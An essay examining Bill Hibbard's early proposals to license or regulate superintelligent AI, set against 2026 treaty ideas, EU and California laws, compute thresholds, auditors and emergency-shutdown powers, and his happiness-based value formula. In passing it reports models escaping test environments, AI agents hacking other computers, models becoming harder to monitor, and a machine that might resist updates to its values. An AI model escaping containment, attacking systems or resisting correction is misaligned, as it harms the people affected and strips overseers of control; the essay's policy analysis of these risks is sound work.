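Early efforts to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. This record is a partial success for nuclear weapons, but a similar one could be a complete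 failure for superintelligence, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats even one such machine as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

Still, Hibbard said only that a ban was impossible "in the long run". The Statement and the treaty don't depend on a permanent ban. A ban that held for 20 years and then failed would have served its purpose if researchers had learned to build safe machines by then.

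Such a delay is easier than Hibbard expected because AI development depends on a few chip makers. The most advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can track more easily than knowledge. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Hibbard foresaw part of this in 2003, when he argued that having to hide their computers, designers and network connections would hobble outlaw projects. He was defending regulation, but the same obstacles would hinder anyone trying to evade a ban.

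His prediction that enforcement gets harder with time still looks right. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3^t

which falls below 10²², the level at which the treaty requires no approval, after a little more than four years. The treaty restricts research for this reason. If the restriction failed, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary computers.

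A licensing system based on computation would have the same difficulty, so falling costs are a reason to act early under either policy, not a reason to choose regulation over a ban. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

National bans would gain little time. The treaty proposal estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China that other countries ignored might gain a couple of years. Hibbard had a similar worry about regulation and hoped that democracies would stay richer and build a safe machine first.

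### Finding outlaw projects

Hibbard's strongest practical objection to a ban is that it stops law-abiding projects and may leave development to outlaws. Under regulation, a well-funded public project could stay ahead of them. In 2003 he imagined an American effort like the Manhattan Project, with far more money than any secret group could raise. Its machines could then search for illegal ones, which he concluded was safer than "waiting for a surprise from some outlaw effort".

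The plan assumes that the public project has already solved the safety problem. A superintelligence that pursued its own aims would be more dangerous than most of the outlaw projects it was meant to find, and it might hide or join them. Joy's objection to shields applies here. Hibbard thought that safe machines could check one another's designs, but people would still have to make the first one safe without that help. A superintelligence also can't detect outlaw projects in the years before it exists, when one of them would be most likely to win the race.

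Much of the work of finding hidden data centers may not require superintelligence. Investigators could use weaker AI, which a ban on superintelligence could allow, to search shipping records, satellite images and electricity use. But if a hostile state protected a project, other governments that found it would still have to choose among sanctions, force and accepting the risk.

Waiting will not necessarily make the first machine safe. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to halt development because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. But they admit that the treaty could fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh a rival's secret project against building superintelligence themselves. If researchers had made little progress by then, the delay would have given secret projects time to catch up while adding little safety.

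### The libertarian backlash

Hibbard gives no example of a ban that led to total freedom, and opposition to AI rules in 2026 arose without a ban. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects burdensome regulation and, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Opponents of a ban may therefore fight Hibbard's middle course just as hard.

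A proposed ban could even make regulation easier to pass by making it look moderate. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". One campaigner's response is weak evidence, but it is at least as strong as Hibbard's evidence for a backlash. The danger of a backlash is greater after a ban passes. If the ban proved too broad or cut off a treatment that people needed, angry voters might elect a government that repealed all the rules together.

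### When a ban becomes a license

A strict licensing law can forbid exactly the same things as a ban with an exit condition. Suppose a regulator licenses a superintelligence only if its builder shows that the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. A regulator who believed even the lower figure would reject every application until the evidence changed.

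Under his value condition, Hibbard would also have to forbid a machine if nobody could show that it valued everyone's long-term life satisfaction.

Unlike an ordinary license, the Statement requires public support as well as safety, so voters could refuse a machine that every scientist trusted. Companies waiting for a license would also keep their chips, staff and investors, and the staff and investors would have reason to press the regulator for approval. A long ban would probably break up some of those teams, which would weaken the pressure but also leave fewer experts to judge when the ban should end.

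The US bill would both ban and regulate. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that once the pause ended, companies would need government authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. This is close to what Hibbard wanted, but the permanent ban on superintelligence is not, because no evidence of safety would lift it. OpenAI's proposal to raise limits on AI gradually as safety techniques improve is closer to the Statement on this point, though the company has not said who should decide when the techniques are good enough.

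## What a regulation would say and how it would be enforced

A licensing law needs a text that inspectors and courts can apply. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to propose a single regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He wrote that everyone who argued for regulating AI had so far failed to do this. Hibbard posted a draft three days later. He warned that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine it.

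Under the one-sentence rule, if a machine learns and can carry out N or more operations a second, its builders must start it with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. Hibbard expected a real regulation to be much longer once experts had worked on it.

### The draft clause by clause

In the draft, a machine learns if its responses to inputs change over time. An email filter does that, so the number N has to separate dangerous machines from harmless ones. The definition could also miss dangerous machines. A company can train a model, freeze its internal settings and then sell it, and a lawyer could argue that the product no longer learns, so inspectors would have to apply the rule during training.

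Experts in human behavior would train software to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that software would supply the required value. If legislators write the wrong value into law, every law-abiding builder will make the same mistake. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's design was invariably fatal, and said that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit it. Hibbard answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety only "by eliminating intelligence".

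The value clause would also make today's chatbots illegal, however well they behaved. Builders first train a language model to predict text and only later reward it for being helpful, so human happiness is not its initial value. In a message three days before the draft, Hibbard argued that even designs that don't appear to rely on rewards are fundamentally learning to satisfy some values. Even if that is true, an inspector would still find no happiness value to check.

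Hibbard's rule would not affect most weather models, because they don't learn. Owners of "mundane" learning systems that needed more than N operations a second could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Anyone who disputed a decision could go to court, where both sides would have lawyers and expert witnesses. The draft doesn't specify a penalty. He thought governments would need to enforce the rule only until the singularity, when safe machines could take over the job.

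### Operations per second

Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to avoid restricting ordinary computing but low enough to prevent intelligence significantly greater than human. He guessed 10¹⁵, based on the opinions of various experts.

NVIDIA's product page for the H100, a chip for training and running AI models, lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. NVIDIA explains in a footnote to the data sheet that this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero, and that the speed is half as high without it, or about 0.99 × 10¹⁵. A single chip is therefore almost exactly at Hibbard's limit, and a server with eight of them is at nearly eight times the limit.

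The answer also depends on what counts as an operation, which the draft doesn't define. In less precise 8-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second without the shortcut and is clearly over the limit. In the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for precise simulations, it performs at most 6.7 × 10¹³, and an owner would need 15 chips to reach N.

Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in a large facility, and the one he gave as an example performed 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. A single H100 is now about that fast, even in 64-bit arithmetic. If his limit were law today, a university department with one AI server would need an exemption, and inspectors would have to examine thousands of harmless machines to find the few that mattered. Raising the limit, N, would help only until ordinary chips reached the new one.

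### Total training operations

Current laws mostly avoid this problem by counting all the operations that go into training a model. The total is

C = n × s × u × t

where n is the number of chips, s the speed of each, u the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice, and t the training time in seconds. The important thresholds are 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the first and about 3,170 years to reach the second. No university department will cross either by accident. A company with 20,000 such chips running at 40% of full speed would cross the first in about two weeks and the second in about 145 days.

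A run of that size is also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. This supports Hibbard's claim that inspectors could find serious projects by the resources they consume.

One drawback of totals is that they are known only after training, so a regulator who wants to act earlier has to rely on the company's plans. By contrast, an inspector can read a chip's speed off a data sheet before anyone switches it on. The total also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, although many models perform better when they can work on an answer for longer.

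A company could try to stay below a threshold by ending a training run early and improving the model afterwards. California's law prevents this by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the original run's total, as the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

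### How better algorithms erode both limits

Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and about 4 × 10²³ in five. By then it would be below both thresholds but just as dangerous.

A speed limit weakens in the same way. If human-level work needed 10¹⁵ operations a second now, it would need only 10¹¹ in a little over eight years. Hibbard listed a similar case among the "wild cards" that could upset his plan. He imagined that Novamente, an AI project of the time, reached human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations a second, and said only that strategy would have to adapt.

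Cheaper and faster chips create the opposite problem by letting more companies, including those far behind the leaders, afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while also covering harmless ones.

The California Legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), where it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from 2027 onward. It would also have exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train, according to the analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 1047*. A chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the two limits coincide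 if a chip-hour costs $3.60. The cost limit would have protected small companies, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model once someone could train one for $100 million or less.

### One government project or licensed companies

Hibbard described two ways to enforce his rule. Under the strict one, only the government could develop learning machines above N. Contractors could take part, as they do in making nuclear weapons, and the government's project could pursue several competing designs, as the Manhattan Project did with its two types of bomb. Its large budget would also draw talented designers away from illegal projects. Hibbard could easily imagine spending on the scale of the federal budget, then $2.3 trillion, or the defense budget of $0.4 trillion, though he set no figure.

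Under the looser version, private projects could get licenses. Inspectors would work inside each design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. In both versions, the national academies of engineering and science would oversee reviews of every design. In another message from the same month, Hibbard said governments should screen the people who teach young AIs as carefully as they screen people who control major weapons.

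The strict version fits badly with Hibbard's prediction that governments would make their machines value political and military power. He relied on an "aggressive public movement" to keep the government honest, but a movement would struggle to monitor a secret project like the Manhattan Project. Under licensing, more builders could make mistakes, but no single owner would control everything, and an independent inspector would see each design.

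Something like the looser version began to appear in 2026. Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike Hibbard's inspectors, these evaluators cannot withhold a license, and the company that invites them can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November study.

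### Limits built into chips

Hibbard noticed that computer chips are everywhere but are made in relatively few places. Industry was then discussing building copyright protection into every chip, which he opposed, but he thought a similar device could enforce his rule. A powerful chip would detect when it was working with many others on one closely connected problem, and would stop unless its owner had an inspection certificate.

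He also suggested restricting sales of any chip faster than N/M, with M at 1,000 or 10,000. People could freely buy chips that perform up to 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second, respectively, and would need to connect at least M of them to reach N. Faster chips would go only to inspected computing centers. He thought 10¹² was plenty for sound and pictures, and experts expected the chip technology of the time to reach its limit at about that speed, but it went further. The PlayStation 5, a games console, performs about 10¹³ operations a second, so under either limit it could be sold only to inspected computing centers.

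The certificate is more useful today than the numbers, because a government could apply it to AI chips alone and raise the speed limit as technology improved. But whoever issues certificates could switch off the world's largest computers, and a thief who stole the means of issuing them could license an illegal project.

Hibbard expected the police to rely on informers as well. An ambitious project needs many people, and people take bribes, quarrel and report one another. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. With fewer people protected, a regulator will hear less about what goes on inside a company.

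For other countries, Hibbard proposed treaties that would forbid military use of learning machines above N and create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programs are not making weapons. Such a body could count chips fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble telling military use from civilian use, because the same computers can do both.

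### The law at the end of 2026

No government has adopted Hibbard's required value, and none of the laws below requires a license to train a powerful model. The European Union comes closest to giving officials the power to stop one. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had legal duties there since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

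Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with sales of €50 billion a year, 3% is €1.5 billion.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach as a way to collect evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed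 to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but gives officials ways to check their claims.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It recommends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Hibbard's N is one detailed rule that the technology overtook.

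On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved private auditors called independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires all AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires AI companies to be audited. California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state agency until January 2028 to complete its main tasks, and mandatory registration was due to start in 2029. An executive order of September 18 moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside the leading companies.

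The same order convened four experts, whose recommendations Newsom released on November 18. The recommendations would replace companies' own standards with state standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes standards for all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* mentions only major developers of advanced models. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

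Under the proposed regulation, which is not yet law, officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe could order a company to halt a model at once. The company could ask a court to suspend the order, but the order would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger had passed.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Penalty or power |
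|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft, 2003 | A learning machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second | Human happiness as the only initial value | Government inspectors, with oversight by the national academies | License refused under the looser version; no fine named |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation and a training summary; risk assessment and incident reports for the largest models | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million; restricted access |
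| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State officials, mostly from company reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | None, because companies volunteer | None for AI companies | State-approved private auditors | None for refusing an audit |
| California proposals, November 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Meet state standards and pass independent tests | Licensed auditors | Emergency shutdown |

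Hibbard's draft differs from the laws in force mainly in the burden of proof. The draft would require designers to convince an inspector before they build, whereas SB 53 lets a company build without prior approval as long as it describes its precautions and keeps to them.

### Whether officials can judge a design

Besides doubting that officials could recognize a safe design, Yudkowsky admitted in his first reply to Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He thought forcing a friendly design on someone who opposed it had no chance of working.

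Hibbard called it an "ignorant prejudice" to think that all government employees are stupid, since some had built the atomic bomb and others were curing diseases. He added that designers would have to explain their designs to inspectors, so the inspectors wouldn't need to work them out alone. If some designers refused, he argued, others just as able would cooperate.

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how Yudkowsky's preferred design would become compulsory without government action. The only other route he could see was for the Singularity Institute to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react.

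Recent experience has strengthened Yudkowsky's objection. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to European leaders, whose signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to verify things like computation and test results. The European Union also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

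More officials would help with some of this, but perhaps not with the central difficulty of monitoring the models. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the builders can't follow what a model is doing, an inspector in the design team probably can't either.

Officials can still test a model's behavior, and they don't need to understand its internal workings to establish that it broke out of a test environment. Hibbard's burden of proof would also help, because an inspector who couldn't tell whether a design was safe would refuse the license. Licensing might then work as a ban.

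### Whether there would be time

Goertzel thought a soft takeoff offered many obvious safeguards, including government regulation and careful peer review, and that a hard takeoff did not. He forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring.

Hibbard accepted the logic but expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because difficult technical problems would remain and good judgment takes long experience. He thought regulating the research of 2003 would be counterproductive. He expected voters to become frightened and politicians to act once machines surprised people with their intelligence.

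The second half of that prediction looks fairly accurate. There have been public warnings of the danger so far, and Newsom issued his order and received recommendations within two months, after what his office described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in other computers.

But ordinary legislation is slow even by the standards of a soft takeoff. A California Senate committee heard SB 813 in April 2025, and the state agency's final deadline under the statute is January 2028, about 32 months later. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, companies would make as much progress in that time as they would have made in about five years at the previous year's pace, and more if the pace kept rising.

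Incident reports can also be slow. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so a takeoff that lasted a week would be over before a report was due. The California experts would shorten the period to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also make developers disclose how much computation they use to automate AI research, which could let officials see an acceleration while it was happening. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

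A hard takeoff may never happen, but the possibility means a government may need powers it can use within hours, and it would have to create them well beforehand. One such power is to order an emergency shutdown, which works only if the company still controls the model. The experts would therefore require developers to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down.

### Careful and reckless builders

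Another objection is that rules slow the builders who obey them and leave the others free to win. Hibbard expected the need for secrecy to hamper illegal projects, and he thought major companies would cooperate if the government enforced the rules aggressively.

Voluntary rules are most open to this objection. SB 813 sets up a "voluntary flexible framework", according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A careful company will pay for an audit and correct what the auditor finds, while a careless rival can save money by skipping it. An audit can reduce a company's legal liability under the law, but that incentive is weakest for a company that already expects to fail.

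The incidents of 2026 also weaken the objection. They involved OpenAI and Anthropic, two well-known companies that have called for safety rules, rather than a reckless outsider. For now, rules that reach only a handful of rich companies cover much of the risk.

This advantage may not last. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, smaller companies will be able to build what only the largest can build today, and some of them will be harder to find. The experts' proposals would therefore do the most good in the next few years.

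### Other countries

Hibbard called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem", but he took comfort in believing that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and that democracies were learning to work together. This part of his reply is weaker now than when he wrote it, because neither trend has held up well since 2003 and China, which is not a democracy, now has some of the strongest AI companies.

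European Union law partly substitutes for a treaty. It covers any company that offers a model in Europe, so the Commission can question and fine American companies without the US government's consent. Control over access to a rich market gives the Commission real influence over products, but less over models that companies use only for their own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

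The Commission would still like an international agreement. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes, it renewed its efforts after the American midterm elections, hoping that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make an agreement easier to reach. It is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but has not yet persuaded Trump.

Governments disagree within the United States too. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, executives of the largest AI companies met Trump in late September to support a federal approach that favors self-regulation, while Newsom was considering dozens of bills on AI and privacy. California has unusual influence for a single state because several leading AI companies have their headquarters there. A company could move some of its work elsewhere, but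 giving up Californian customers and staff would be harder.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to keep the police from becoming "corrupt or lazy". California's experience supports his concern. The legislature dropped some of SB 53's safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

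SB 813 was originally much more generous to the industry. The version that legislators examined in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have protected a company from civil lawsuits over harm from a model if a private organization had certified the model. Another draft would have made courts presume that the company had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law drops the immunity.

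Auditors are under pressure even when nobody is corrupt. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. AB 1405 bars from an audit anyone who has a financial interest in the result or who was responsible for the work at the company in the past 12 months. These rules remove obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who depends on the company for access or for the next contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

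The experts recommend that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the license of any that lose their independence. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself, so that a company could no longer drop an auditor for finding too many problems. Auditors would have to give regulators their findings without redactions. Whistleblower protections would also cover contractors and former employees, who may have less to lose by speaking out.

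The small number of specialists makes regulatory capture harder to avoid. *Trust but Verify* lists 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and another the California Office of Emergency Services, which would investigate every emergency shutdown under the proposals. One adviser now works at OpenAI. These moves are not necessarily improper, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would have few competent people to choose from. It is therefore hard to find inspectors who meet both of Hibbard's requirements, that they understand the designs and owe nothing to the designers.

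Public attention may be the best protection, as Tabarrok argued, and there was far more of it in 2026 than when SB 53 passed. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week Newsom released the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposals have yet to go through the legislature, where SB 53 lost some of its strongest provisions.

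## Requiring superintelligent minds to value everyone

Even an honest inspector who understood every design would need a standard for judging them. Hibbard proposed one in 2008 as the main term of his new social contract, which would allow a mind to have significantly more than normal human intelligence only if it values the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

The condition follows from Hibbard's preference for choosing a machine's motives over trying to contain it. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to harm people. Such laws are always ambiguous, and in the 2001 column Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A mind that wanted people to do well would have no reason to look for loopholes.

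### What the condition requires

Hibbard thought it respected people's freedom more to let them express their own satisfaction than to write a formula for well-being. The 2008 article adds these details:

- Long-term satisfaction with life counts for more than momentary pleasure.
- Unhappiness counts for more than happiness, so the machine concentrates on the people who most need help.
- The machine keeps relearning who counts as a mind and how minds show their feelings, and it corrects itself against the general human consensus.
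- It may add computing power only if it predicts that its better forecasts will make others happier on balance.
- The dead count as maximally unhappy, so the machine always tries to prevent death.

The condition sets no minimum for how much a mind must value other people. A company could give its machine a value that was 99.9% profit and 0.1% everyone's satisfaction and still meet the condition. Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation avoided this by making human happiness the only initial value. A license based on the 2008 wording would need to set a minimum weight for everyone's satisfaction.

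The requirement also depends on who counts. The 2005 draft covers all humans, but the 2008 condition covers all intelligent minds, which would include other machines. Somebody could build a million machine minds that were easy to satisfy and claim a share of the benefits for each. Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2006 that the people whom the machine already recognized should teach it which other people to recognize. This would help the machine keep up as people changed their bodies, but it would also let the recognized people exclude others, as a consensus of recognized members would have excluded slaves in many past societies.

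The limit on computing power has a simpler flaw. The machine itself makes the forecast that determines whether it may grow, so a machine that overrated its own usefulness would always find growth justified.

### A formula and three people

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, put a similar requirement into mathematical form in 2012. Slightly simplified, the machine chooses the actions that it expects to give the highest value of

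V = Σₜ γᵗ × [f(s₁ₜ) + f(s₂ₜ) + … + f(sₙₜ)]

where s₁ₜ is the first person's satisfaction in year t, and so on for all n people. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later years count. The function f rises with satisfaction, but by less and less, as a square root does. Mathematicians call such a function concave.

Suppose that a drug raises someone's satisfaction by 1 point this year and lowers it by 0.2 points in each of the next ten years. Leaving f aside, if γ is 0.5, the later losses add up to about 0.2 points, so the machine supplies the drug. If γ is 0.99, they add up to about 1.9 points, so it doesn't. Hibbard wanted γ close to 1. But a high γ doesn't protect against a drug that keeps people in a pleasant stupor for life, so s has to measure satisfaction with life rather than pleasure.

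The function f decides how the machine trades one person's satisfaction against another's. Take three people, a scale from 0 to 10, and two possible outcomes:

| Satisfaction of the three people | Average | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 7.00 |
| 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 7.14 |

The first outcome has the higher average, but the second is better for the least happy person and has the larger sum of square roots. The two sums are close, and the first outcome's would be larger if its unhappy person were at 1.3.

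Hibbard's texts use different rules. The 2005 draft follows Rawls and tells the machine to make the least happy people as happy as possible, which corresponds to the minimum. The 2008 article only gives unhappiness more weight, and the 2012 formula uses a concave function. Hibbard wrote in both 2005 and 2008 that his principle would prevent a tyranny of the majority. That is true of the minimum, but not necessarily of the others. Suppose that oppressing one person lowers him from 5 to 1 and raises each oppressor from 6 to 9. On the square-root scale, he loses 1.24 and each oppressor gains 0.55, so the machine would protect him from two oppressors but not from three. A more sharply curved function would protect him from more of them, but a large enough majority could still outweigh him unless the function fell without limit near zero.

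The formula also assumes that one person's rating of 6 means the same as another's. Hibbard put everyone's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 but admitted that he knew no unambiguous way to make them comparable. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he called the concave weighting "a hack". That is fair, because choosing f is a political decision that calculation can't settle.

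### Deaths and births

A machine that maximized the average satisfaction of living people could improve its score by letting the unhappy die. If three people have satisfaction levels of 9, 9 and 1, the death of the third raises the average from 6.33 to 9. Averaging the square roots of these levels doesn't remove the problem, because that average also rises, from 2.33 to 3. Hibbard recognized this danger in 2001 and suggested modeling such machines on a mother who values each of her children.

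Counting the dead as zero removes the incentive. The death then changes the outcome to 9, 9, 0, which lowers the average to 6, the minimum to 0 and the sum of square roots to 6.

The square-root scale also creates new difficulties. If the machine can save only one of two people, one with a happiness of 9 and the other with a happiness of 1, the happier person's death would reduce the total by three points and the other's by only one. The machine would therefore save the happier person, even though the rule favors the unhappy in everything else.

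If illness kept a person's happiness at zero, the machine would score him the same alive or dead, so it would have no reason to keep him alive. If his score were 0.1, it would have a reason to keep him alive even if he begged to die. Hibbard hoped that a superintelligence would leave nobody inconsolably unhappy, and he treated euthanasia as a political question. He also noticed that under a rule of helping the least happy, one inconsolable person could stop the machine from helping anyone else.

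The dead would cause the same problem, and much sooner. If they stay on the list at zero, the minimum is zero from the first death onward, whatever happens to the living. The machine would then have no reason to prefer one outcome over another. A rule that moved on to the next-worst-off person whenever the minimum could not change would fix this, but the 2005 draft doesn't include one.

Births pose an even harder problem. If a child at 4 joins the three people at 9, 9 and 1, the average falls from 6.33 to 5.75, so a machine that maximized the average would discourage the birth even if the child would be glad to live. Keeping the dead on the list makes this worse, since every mortal child eventually dies and counts as another zero. A machine that maximized the sum of square roots would instead prefer ten people at 1, whose sum is 10, to three people at 9, whose sum is 9, even though the ten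 would have almost nothing and the three would have good lives.

In 2012, Hibbard avoided some of this by fixing the list of people on the day the machine starts. The machine then gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. But a child born the next day would count only as much as people on the list cared about her. He saw that the machine ought to update the list from time to time, and that letting its values change carried risks. A machine that foresaw an update might also try to prevent it, because after the update it would no longer pursue what it values now.

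### Signs of happiness

The formula is useless if s measures the wrong thing. The draft regulation relied on software that recognizes expressions of happiness. This idea came from the 2001 column, in which Hibbard wanted to build such recognition into powerful machines as their basic emotion. In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would be satisfied with an imaginary drug he called "euphoride", or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work properly until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins.

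Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind has a model of the world, which would connect happiness with family, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother as it learns. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

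The argument resumed in 2006, after Yudkowsky suggested in a book chapter that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize people better than people do and wouldn't mistake a picture for a person. Yudkowsky answered that nobody gives the machine its code to read and correct: "The AI *is* the code." He argued that an early machine couldn't make molecular faces, so nobody would correct it for counting them as smiles, and that by the time it could make them, people's frowns would be too few to matter.

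Yudkowsky expanded on this in his post *Magical Categories* with a story he said might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with hidden tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new ones. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, pictures labeled "smile" and "not a smile" fit a concept that includes molecular faces just as well as one that excludes them. Even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

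Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had given particular examples without showing a general problem. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also rejects such scenarios and argues that they rest partly on a misuse of the word "intelligence".

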